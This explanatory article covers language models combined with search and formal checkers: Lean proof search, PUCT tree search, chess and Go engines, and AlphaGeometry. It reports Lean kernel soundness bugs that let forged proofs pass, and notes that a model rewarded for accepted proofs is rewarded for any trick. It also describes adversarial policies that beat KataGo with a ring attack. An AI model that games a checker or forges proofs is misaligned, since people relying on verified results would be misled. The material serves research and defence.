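# Language models combined with explicit search and formal verifiers

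## Proposer, search and checker: the parts of a hybrid system

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given an input, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a program draws from those probabilities to write a continuation one token at a time. The continuation can be an essay, a chess move, a line of code or a step in a proof. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the output is correct, and the output doesn't show why the model gave one continuation a higher probability than another.

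A hybrid system combines a language model with conventional software. The model proposes a step, a search procedure determines what to do with the proposal, and a separate program accepts or rejects the result by fixed rules. A chess engine is partly similar, since it combines a judgment about which moves look good with an explicit search through the positions they lead to. People credit chess engines with being open to inspection, because a person can look at the lines the engine searched, and with being reliable in positions nobody prepared the engine for. They find both qualities lacking in language models. The question is whether hybrid systems regain these qualities or only move the opaque judgment into the model that proposes steps.

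### The parts

The *proposer* is the learned model that suggests the next step, construction, proof or program. The *search* is the procedure outside the model that determines which proposals to expand, drop or revisit. It can be a tree with thousands of branches or a simple loop that prompts the model again after each failed attempt. *Harness* is a broader term for the code around a model, which supplies tools, feedback, memory and a stopping rule.

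Two other parts, which are easily confused, judge what the proposer produces. An *evaluator* scores how promising a state or candidate is. The score may come from a trained network or from a measurement such as a program's running time, and it can be wrong. A *checker*, or formal verifier, accepts or rejects a candidate by fixed rules, regardless of how plausible it looks. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of language models in formal mathematics, warn that a learned score is not equivalent, as evidence, to a proof assistant's check. A system can tolerate an evaluator that is wrong a third of the time, because the errors waste search effort, but it cannot rely on a checker that accepts even one false proof.

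### A three-line proof in Lean

Much of the recent mathematical work uses Lean as its checker. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematical statements and proofs, and the software checks them mechanically. The small example below follows one that Tanimoto (2025) uses to introduce such proofs in *Introduzione alla formalizzazione della matematica in Lean*, a doctoral course in Rome.

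```
example (p q r : Prop) (hqr : q → r) (hpq : p → q) (hp : p) : r := by
  apply hqr
  apply hpq
  exact hp
```

The top line is the statement, which introduces three propositions, p, q and r, and three named assumptions: q implies r (`hqr`), p implies q (`hpq`), and p holds (`hp`). The claim, r, comes after the last colon. The word `by` opens a proof by *tactics*, which are commands that transform the current goals. A *goal* is a claim that still needs a proof, together with the assumptions available for it. The only goal at the start is r. Since q implies r, `apply hqr` replaces the goal r with q. `apply hpq` then replaces q with p, and `exact hp` closes this last goal because `hp` is a proof of p.

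A language model can take the person's place. The harness sends the model the current state as text, in this case the three assumptions and the goal r. If the model proposes `exact hp`, Lean runs the tactic and returns an error, because `hp` proves p and the goal is r. The search drops that branch, or returns the error message to the model, and requests another proposal. If the model then proposes `apply hqr`, Lean runs it and returns the new goal q. The evaluator, if there is one, scores how likely q is to be proved, and the search either continues from q or tries something else at r. Two more good proposals finish the proof. The failed proposal took some time but is not part of the finished proof.

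A tactic can also split one goal into several. In an example from Lean's tutorial, `apply And.intro` turns a goal of the form "A and B" into one goal for A and another for B. The proof must establish both, which makes searching for proofs different from searching for chess moves.

Most interesting proofs build on earlier theorems. *Mathlib* is Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems, and a proposer can cite a theorem from it by name in a single tactic. Mathlib also provides training data. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a Lean prover that was fine-tuned at Meta AI on data including about 144,000 human-written proof steps. A branch of mathematics that Mathlib barely covers should therefore be hard, because the proposer has few theorems to cite and has had few examples to learn from.

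### What the kernel guarantees

Anybody can write a tactic, and tactics can be large and messy programs, so Lean is designed not to depend on their being correct. When a tactic runs, it produces a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument in Lean's basic logical language. The *kernel*, the small core of Lean, then checks every inference in that record. The guide *What is the kernel?* points out that someone who trusts the kernel can therefore ignore the possibility of bugs in the search. The same is true when the proposer is a language model with billions of unreadable weights, because the kernel checks the resulting proof in the same way.

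According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel checks whether a theorem has a valid proof, but not what the theorem statement means. A misformalization, a formal statement that does not mean what its author intended, can therefore pass every mechanical check. The manual also tells users to list the axioms behind a proof, because the editor marks the proof as successful even when an earlier lemma contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument.

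How much more a user has to do depends on where the proof came from. The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This seems right for a model that is rewarded in training when Lean accepts its proofs, since it is also rewarded for any trick that gets a proof accepted. For these cases the manual recommends the tool comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and confirms that the proved statement matches one that a trusted person wrote beforehand.

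The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs, two of which were fixed in July 2026. Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which any theorem follows. It was fixed on 22 July and did not affect comparator (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar discovered the second, which was fixed six days later and affected comparator as well as the kernel (Lean, 2026). The independent checker nanoda did not have this second bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

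Kumar had built a bogus Lean proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem on whole numbers, as a demonstration. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, anyone who reviewed the source, including Anthropic's model Claude, was able to find the cheat. The post offers a bet that within a year some such false "proof" will survive both AI and human scrutiny. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the developers' account, describes the bug as an implementation error rather than a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. It adds that the bug could be reached only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the ordinary front end. Someone writing an honest proof would be unlikely to do that by accident.

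The practical defence is to check proofs with several kernels. Lean's kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one written in Lean that can recheck all of Mathlib, running 20 to 50% slower than the original. Two independent programs can still both be wrong, as Kumar showed, but a forged proof would have to exploit a flaw in each.

### Tree search and the price of a low prior

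A proof of ten steps with six candidates at each step gives about 60 million possible sequences. Lean cuts many of them off early, but the search still needs some way to choose where to spend its effort. The standard method in game programs of the AlphaZero type is Monte Carlo tree search, a name that Rémi Coulom, the author of a Go program, coined in 2006. The method grows a tree whose nodes are states (board positions or proof states) and whose branches are steps, by repeating four operations:

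- **Selection.** Start at the root and keep following the branch with the highest score, until the path reaches a node that the search has not yet expanded.
- **Expansion.** Get candidate steps for that node from the proposer and add them to the tree.
- **Evaluation.** Get a value for the new state from the evaluator. (Early versions played random games to the end, hence "Monte Carlo". AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a neural network.)
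- **Backup.** Carry the value back up the path, and update the average value and the visit count of every step along it.

Everything turns on the score in the selection step. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the usual rule, which goes by the name PUCT:

score = Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has backed up through this step so far. P is the step's *prior*, the probability the proposer gave it before any search. N is the number of visits to the current state, n is the number of those visits that took this step, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. Q favours steps that have done well. The second term favours steps that the proposer gave a high prior and the search has rarely taken. It grows as N grows and shrinks each time the search takes the step.

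Suppose a state has two candidate steps and c = 1. The first has a prior of 0.999 and an average value that stays at 0.6. The second is the brilliant move, but the proposer gave it a prior of only 0.001, and its value starts at 0 because the search has never tried it.

| Visits so far (N) | Score of the favoured step | Score of the low-prior step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.699 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.610 | 0.100 |
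| 100,000 | 0.603 | 0.316 |
| 362,000 | 0.602 | 0.602 |

So the brilliant move gets its first visit after about 360,000 visits to its rival. This number is proportional to the inverse square of the prior, so with a prior of 0.01 the first visit would have come after fewer than 4,000. Whether 360,000 visits is a lot depends on the domain. AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 chess positions a second, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), so the delay at the root of its tree would be four or five seconds. A prover that needs a second per visit would take 100 hours.

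Engineers can soften the penalty on low-prior steps by increasing c. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), c starts at about 2.5 and rises with the number of visits. With those settings, the search would first try the same move after a little over 30,000 visits. But a larger c also makes the search use more visits on bad steps, and nearly all low-prior steps are bad.

Chess has a complete list of legal moves, so a search that runs long enough will try every move with a prior above zero. In Lean, as Lample and colleagues point out, the number of tactics one could apply to a goal is unlimited, so their system samples some from the model and searches among those. A tactic that the proposer never samples has no score, and the search never considers it. When Lean rejects every tactic sampled at a goal, their search marks the goal as invalid, values it at 0 and removes the tactics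 higher in the tree that led to it. The goal may still be provable, because the label means only that none of the sampled tactics worked.

A tactic can split a goal into several subgoals, and it is useful only if all of them can be proved. Lample and colleagues therefore multiply the values of the subgoals, so two subgoals with an estimated 50% chance each give the tactic a value of 0.25. For simplicity, they treat the subgoals as independent. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, also changes the search.

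To see how much the evaluator contributes, they also ran the search without it, giving every unsolved leaf a value of 0.5. On held-out theorems in Metamath, another formal language, the share proved fell from 57.4% to 52.2%, but the proofs it found were as valid as before.

### Soundness and coverage

A system is *sound* if it accepts no wrong answers. Its *coverage* is how reliably it finds a correct answer when one exists. Soundness depends on the checker, while coverage depends on the proposer and the search, so a sound system can still have poor coverage.

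Suppose a theorem has only one proof, which takes ten steps, and the system draws six independent samples at each step. If each sample has a 5% chance of being the right step, the chance that at least one of the six is right is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The chance of finding all ten steps is then (1 − 0.95⁶)¹⁰, or about 1.7 in a million. If each sample instead has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of finding all ten is (1 − 0.5⁶)¹⁰, or about 85%.

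Both systems use the same checker and are sound, but one is nearly useless on this theorem, while the other usually has the steps it needs to prove it. The weaker proposer could catch up by drawing about 81 samples at every step, but the search tree would be far larger. No number of samples is enough if the proposer has zero chance of generating one of the ten steps. Real theorems tend to have more than one proof, which makes them easier than this example, but the proposer may well have less than a 5% chance of generating the decisive step in a hard proof, which would make the search much harder.

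*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same division for planning, with language models guessing plans and external critics vetting them. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested this on scheduling problems, with up to ten rounds of feedback from critics that applied the benchmarks' own rules. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a correct travel itinerary in 3.43% of cases. With the critics' feedback it reached 40%, and every approved itinerary had satisfied all the critics. On the 200 hardest problems, which were trips through ten cities, GPT-4o went from 0 correct answers to 6. The critics were as reliable on ten-city trips as on three-city ones, but the model rarely produced a ten-city itinerary they could approve.

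Those scores are old, and current models would surely do better. But whatever the scores, a generate-and-test system is limited by its generator, and an incomplete generator may never output the right answer, as *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) notes.

### Tests for inspectability and robustness

"Can a person inspect it?" runs together three questions that can have different answers for the same system.

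One consideration is whether a person can check the result. In Lean, they do this by reading the statement, listing the axioms and running the kernel, or preferably two kernels. They don't need to know how the proof was found.

A tree search can also leave a record that a person can read, with every state it visited, every tactic that Lean rejected, and all the values and visit counts. A record of 360,000 visits is too long to read from end to end, but a person can still find out why the search preferred one branch to another, because the selection rule depends only on Q, P, N and n.

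The last question is whether a person can know why the proposer suggested a step, or failed to. The record does not explain this. It shows that the search ignored the brilliant move because its prior was 0.001, but not why the prior was so low. A language model can write out a rationale for its suggestion, but the rationale is more output from the same network, and the kernel has not checked it.

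Robustness requires both soundness and coverage to hold on unusual and adversarial inputs. Unusual inputs mostly threaten coverage. The kernel can check an unusual theorem as easily as a familiar one, but the proposer has seen little like it, so its priors are poor and the search finds nothing. An adversarial input can be designed to attack soundness itself, as Kumar's was. The harm from an empty result depends on the use. A mathematician can try again next month, but a system that returns nothing doesn't help someone who needs a schedule by tomorrow morning, even if it never makes an error.

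### Two answers

The argument that hybrids recover the engines' virtues starts from the fact that nobody has to trust the proposer. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that the verifier should check the answer and the human should check the question. This leaves the human much less to check when the answer runs to thousands of lines and the question to ten. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, divide the work similarly, giving exploration and conjecture to the AI and verification to Lean. On this view, an opaque proposer is no more troubling than a mathematician's unexplained hunch, which referees don't inspect. A better model solves more problems, but the standard for accepting an answer stays the same. A hybrid with a checker even has a safeguard that chess engines usually lack. An engine that misjudges a quiet position plays the bad move, because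 no formal checker reviews its evaluation first.

One can accept that a hybrid's proofs are sound and still argue that the system merely relocates the opacity, and that soundness was never the main difficulty. The theorems it proves, the routes it takes and the theorems it misses without anyone noticing all depend on probabilities that nobody can read. Readers may also learn nothing from a proof that passes the kernel. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that mathematicians had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way. Stronger proposers may make this worse by shrinking the record of the search, which was the part of an engine that people could read. Some provers already generate whole proofs instead of single tactics, as Jiang and colleagues describe, and the record can then shrink to a few failed attempts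 and one that passed.

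## Chess and Go engines: what explicit search shows and where it fails

For most of their history, strong chess engines had two parts that a person could read: a search through possible moves, and a formula, written by programmers, that scored the positions the search reached. Modern engines have kept the search but replaced the formula with a neural network, so they help show which part made engines inspectable and whether search is enough to make a system reliable.

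### From written formulas to neural evaluation

A classical engine looks some number of moves ahead, scores the final positions and works backward from those scores to choose a move, assuming that each side will always choose its best move. *Alpha-beta search* gets the same answer while examining fewer positions. Suppose the engine, playing White, has found that move A leaves it 0.3 pawns ahead. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it 0.7 pawns behind. Black can choose that reply, so B is worth −0.7 at best, and the engine can reject B without examining Black's other replies.

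If each side always has 35 legal moves, there are about 2.25 trillion ways to play the next eight moves (four by each side). Alpha-beta needs to score only about 3 million of the resulting positions if it tries the best moves first. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, usually searched 350,000 to 700,000 positions a second on a single processor thread. At half a million a second, the full search would take 52 days and the alpha-beta search would take six seconds.

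The formula added up terms familiar to chess players, such as material, piece mobility, king safety and pawn structure. A user who disagreed with a score could print the terms and see which one was responsible. The engine also displayed its *principal variation*, the sequence of moves it had calculated as best for both sides. The user could replay this line, or try a different move and see how the engine refuted it.

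People could inspect these engines, but the engines still made mistakes. An engine that searches eight moves ahead can't detect a loss on the tenth, and it may even give up a pawn to delay a loss from the eighth move to the tenth. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

AlphaZero (2017) has no handwritten formula for evaluating positions. Its network both proposes moves and evaluates positions. The only checker is the rules of the game, which determine whether a move is legal and who has won, but not whether a move in the middle of the game is good. Schultz and colleagues put AlphaZero's search at about 10,000 simulations per move, while traditional engines use up to millions.

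A user can still read AlphaZero's lines. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) prints part of AlphaZero's calculation for a position in which most players would continue the kingside attack with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. The printed lines include several replies for Black, and the main line runs for eight moves and ends with the assessment that White is better. A strong player can follow the regrouping step by step, but that assessment rests on the network's value for the final position, and the calculation gives no further reason for it.

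Stockfish adopted a neural evaluation in 2020 and later dropped the hand-written one. It still uses alpha-beta search and displays a principal variation, so the change was easy for users to miss. They can replay the moves as before, but the score at the end of the line no longer breaks down into king safety and pawn structure.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

A wrong evaluation might not matter much if the search could correct it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, which follows AlphaZero's design and was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

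The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It could place stones or pass like any other player, and it could run KataGo's network on any position but not see the network's weights. It started from a random network, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Whenever its tree search reached one of KataGo's turns, it took the move from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so the training began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Once the adversary was winning often enough, the researchers moved it on to later versions, and finally to versions that used more and more search.

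The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers added a hard-coded rule about passing to prevent this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. So they trained another adversary against the repaired program.

The new adversary exploits a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from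 its game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72%, though over only 50 games. About 2,400 times as much search therefore removed roughly a quarter of the adversary's wins.

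Search probably helped so little because it depends on the same faulty evaluator. If the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in nearly every position before the capture, the average of a million such estimates is still close to 99%. Only lines that reach the capture contain evidence against that estimate, and the network's evaluations do little to guide the search toward them. KataGo also has no checker to catch the mistake, as a Lean prover does.

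### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the ring.

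Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, asked whether a more thorough defence would hold. They tested three:

- **More training on ring positions.** KataGo's developers had continued with this, and they added positions from the newer attacks as well.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times.
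- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might explain the trouble with large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals.

In each case they trained a new adversary, and each time it won a large share of games with some version of the ring.

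| Defending program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
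| KataGo May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of these defences held against an opponent trained specifically to break it. The adversary that won 42% of games after the nine rounds had used about a quarter as much computing power as the defence. These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time.

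More search helped much more against some attacks than others. Another adversary, trained without access to the nine rounds, beat the final KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. A further adversary used an attack unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and it also won less often as the search grew. It seems that search can correct a mistake whose consequences appear within a few moves, but the ring takes much longer to close.

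Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the remaining cause. A program that plays only itself may never see a ring attack, because neither side knows how to carry one out. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the defender during an attack. The latest network they tested dates from May 2024, so a later KataGo may do better. But the defenders had a known weakness to fix in a game with simple rules, and beginners can learn to avoid the trap in a short lesson.

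### One model, searched from outside and from inside

Engines run their search in ordinary code, but a language model can also write a search out as text. Schultz and colleagues built both versions from the same model, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The model, MAV, has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of a language model, but it was trained only on games written as text and can't hold a conversation. Given a board, it lists the best moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It learned these estimates from Stockfish's evaluations of about 3 billion chess positions.

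In the external version, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls MAV once for each new position. MAV supplies the values and priors. It also lists the legal moves and writes out the board that results from each, so the program doesn't need the rules of chess. The ratings below are Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo | Average time per search |
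| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2923 | not given |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

Search added nearly 300 Elo points to MAV's rating, but Stockfish's strongest setting reached 3474 with two seconds per move. The comparison also favors MAV, because the researchers anchored the scale to Stockfish's blitz ratings and MAV with search needs twelve minutes for a move, which is too slow for blitz.

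The search is also narrow. It gives 95% of the prior to MAV's top five moves and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over all legal moves. With 35 legal moves, a move outside the top five gets a prior of about 0.0014. Under the selection rule from the previous section, with c = 1 and a rival move whose value stays at 0.6, the search would first try the lower-ranked move after nearly 180,000 simulations. The largest search had 2,000, so in practice it would try MAV's sixth-ranked move only if all the better-ranked ones turned out to have low values.

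For the internal version, the researchers trained MAV further on search trees written out as text. In a single response, the model lists its candidate moves, writes the resulting boards, evaluates them, carries the values back up the tree and chooses a move. The prompt sets the tree's depth and breadth. In one example, MAV's first choice is a move to d6, but after extending its top three candidates by one step, it switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Playing strength rose with response length, up to trees two steps deep and four moves wide.

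The two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable. In the internal experiments, the researchers stopped a game as soon as one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes shuffled its pieces aimlessly in won positions. Both designs gain from a larger budget, but the results don't show which gains more from the same budget.

The external and internal versions differ more clearly in what a user can inspect. In the external version, a program records the visit counts and averages and chooses the move by a fixed rule, so the record describes what the search did. In the internal version, the model writes the tree itself as text. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, but a correctly shaped tree can still contain wrong values or end in a move that doesn't follow from them. Schultz and colleagues note that written reasoning does not always match how a model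 reached its decision. A program could check the moves and arithmetic in each tree, but that would bring back some of the external software.

The external version has its own weakness because MAV works out the board after each move itself and can make mistakes that an ordinary chess program would not. A parser discards any response in the wrong format, but it doesn't catch a correctly formatted board with a piece on the wrong square. On randomly generated boards, many of them impossible in a real game, MAV wrote the next board correctly 99.6% of the time. If errors are independent, a ten-move line from such a board would contain at least one wrong board about 4% of the time.

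### Reading the network itself

Researchers can try to work out how the network judges positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its tree search and asked whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself.

The researchers needed positions that are hard to solve at a glance. From 900,000 online puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about h4 while it is still choosing the first move.

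To test this, the researchers ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution, then copied the internal activity for a single square from the altered run into the original one. This made little difference for most squares, but copying the activity for the third move's destination square in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about six and a half on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also trained a simple probe to read the third move's destination from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

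This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in these puzzles, but it tells us much less than a principal variation would. The researchers could not describe the network's algorithm, they tested only one line per puzzle, and they had selected hard positions that the network had solved. They also had to know the right line before they could look for it, whereas people use engines to find lines they don't know.

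Cruz (2025) later found, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, but that this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier tests on puzzles whose solutions the network had "forgotten", and concluded that learned priors can override look-ahead. If so, finding a sensible procedure inside a network doesn't guarantee that the procedure will determine the network's output.

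Schut and colleagues wanted to extract concepts from AlphaZero that a person could use. They compared the line AlphaZero had chosen in a position with lines its search had rejected, and looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was stronger at each step of the chosen line. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept, a possible reason for preferring one plan to another.

The next two filters left about 17 in every 1,000 candidate concepts. For the first, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested whether it chose the same moves as the full version in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the rest, because they could be described at least as well in terms of human games.

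Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and tried new puzzles. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often afterwards. Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. The method also assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the network's activity, so it would miss concepts that don't. The grandmasters also had to work out for themselves what the example positions had in common, because the researchers never explained the concepts in words.

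## AlphaGeometry: a language model that suggests constructions to a deduction engine

AlphaGeometry is a theorem prover that Google DeepMind published in January 2024. Its language model has a much smaller role than KataGo's network. The model suggests points to add to a diagram, and a conventional program derives every step of the proof by fixed rules. That program also serves as the system's checker, whereas KataGo had no checker to catch its network's mistakes.

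### The loop

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a loop in which the two parts take turns:

1. The deduction engine starts from the premises and applies its rules until it proves the goal or runs out of new facts.
2. If it hasn't proved the goal, the language model reads the problem and any earlier constructions, and suggests one more.
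3. The engine adds the new object to the diagram and runs again.

The engine combines two methods. A *deductive database* applies rules of the form "if X, then Y", such as the rule that two triangles with three pairs of equal sides are congruent. An algebraic module stores facts about angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and looks for new equalities among them. For example, a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d imply that 2b and 2d both equal a + c, so b = d. Each method passes its results to the other until neither finds anything new, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

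The paper's simplest example is the theorem that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. The premise is that AB = AC in triangle ABC, and the goal is to show that the angles at B and C are equal.

- The engine runs on the premise, fails to reach the goal and stops.
- The model suggests a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
- The engine now has two more facts: BD = DC, and D lies on the line BC.
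- Triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. The engine concludes that they are congruent.
- The angles ABD and ACD are therefore equal. Since D lies on BC, these are the base angles of the original triangle.

Everything except the choice of D is mechanical. If the model had suggested a useless point, the engine would have derived true but irrelevant facts about it and stopped again. Whether a theorem needs a new point depends on the engine's rules. The Greek mathematician Pappus proved this theorem without any construction, by comparing the triangle with its mirror image.

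Harder problems need several constructions, and the model's first suggestion is often wrong, so AlphaGeometry uses *beam search*. It keeps the 512 sequences of constructions that the model scores highest, extends each in 32 ways, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

### Training data from random diagrams

Very few olympiad geometry proofs exist in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own from nearly a billion random sets of premises. They ran the deduction engine on each set, then traced every derived fact back to the premises it depends on.

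Suppose a random diagram contains an isosceles triangle ABC and the midpoint D of BC, and the engine derives that the base angles are equal. The trace shows that the proof used D, but neither the triangle nor the conclusion depends on D. The data generator therefore moves D from the premises into the proof as a construction. The model trains on text that lists the premises, the conclusion and the proof in that order, so it learns to produce D when given only the triangle and the goal.

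The process ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, of which 9 million needed a construction. The researchers trained a small model with 151 million parameters, first on the whole set and then on those 9 million. They found none of their test problems in the data.

### Results on 30 olympiad problems

The test set comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. It contains 30 geometry problems from 2000 onward that the researchers could express in AlphaGeometry's language.

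| System | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Deductive database alone | 7 |
| Full engine, with the algebraic module | 14 |
| Full engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without the second stage of training | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The researchers estimated that an average gold medallist would have solved about 25.9 problems. The hand-written heuristics were templates such as "if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, extend AO to a point C with OC = OA". The researchers ran these on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half per problem, to give them a similar amount of computing power to the language model. With the same deduction engine, the language model solved seven more problems than the templates did.

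AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when the researchers cut the beam from 512 sequences to 8. It also solved 21 in each of two separate tests, one with only two rounds of search and one with a fifth of the training data. So most of its score didn't depend on the full search or the full training set.

### AlphaGeometry 2

The first system's formal language could express only 66% of the geometry problems set at the IMO between 2000 and 2024. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) raised this to 88% by extending the language. It can now be used to ask for the size of an angle, state linear equations between lengths or angles, and describe what happens when a point moves along a line. It also allows a point to be defined by three or more conditions at once, which makes even drawing the diagram a hard numerical problem.

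The new engine is over 300 times faster, averaging 3.4 seconds on a benchmark of 25 problems where the old one averaged about 1,180. It can also handle two names for the same point, which allows a common proof technique. Suppose the goal is to show that X, where lines a and b meet, lies on a certain circle. The model can suggest adding a point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on b, then X and X′ are the same point, because two different lines meet only once, and so X lies on the circle.

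AlphaGeometry 2 runs several search trees in parallel, with different language models and settings. Some trees are deep and narrow, others are shallow and wide, and some add several points in one step. When an attempt fails, the engine saves the facts it has proved about the original diagram, but not those about the added points, in a shared database that the other trees can use. The models also receive more information than before, including the facts the engine has derived and those that appear true when measured in the diagram.

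The researchers turned the 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 into 50 formal problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of them, compared with 27 for the first version and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. It failed on two and couldn't express the other six. At IMO 2024, it solved the geometry problem within 30 seconds and, together with AlphaProof, achieved a silver-medal score.

The engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems. On 26 problems that needed constructions, the model's most likely suggestion led to a proof for two. Drawing 32 samples without a search tree raised this to nine. The model's individual suggestions are therefore mostly poor, and the system depends on generating many of them and having the engine try each one.

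### Solvers without a neural proposer

If most suggestions fail, a source of suggestions that takes less compute might do as well, or the system might not need any. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) revisited an algebraic technique that the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. Wu's method gives every point coordinates and turns the premises and the goal into polynomial equations. It then calculates whether the goal's equation follows from the others, without adding any points to the diagram.

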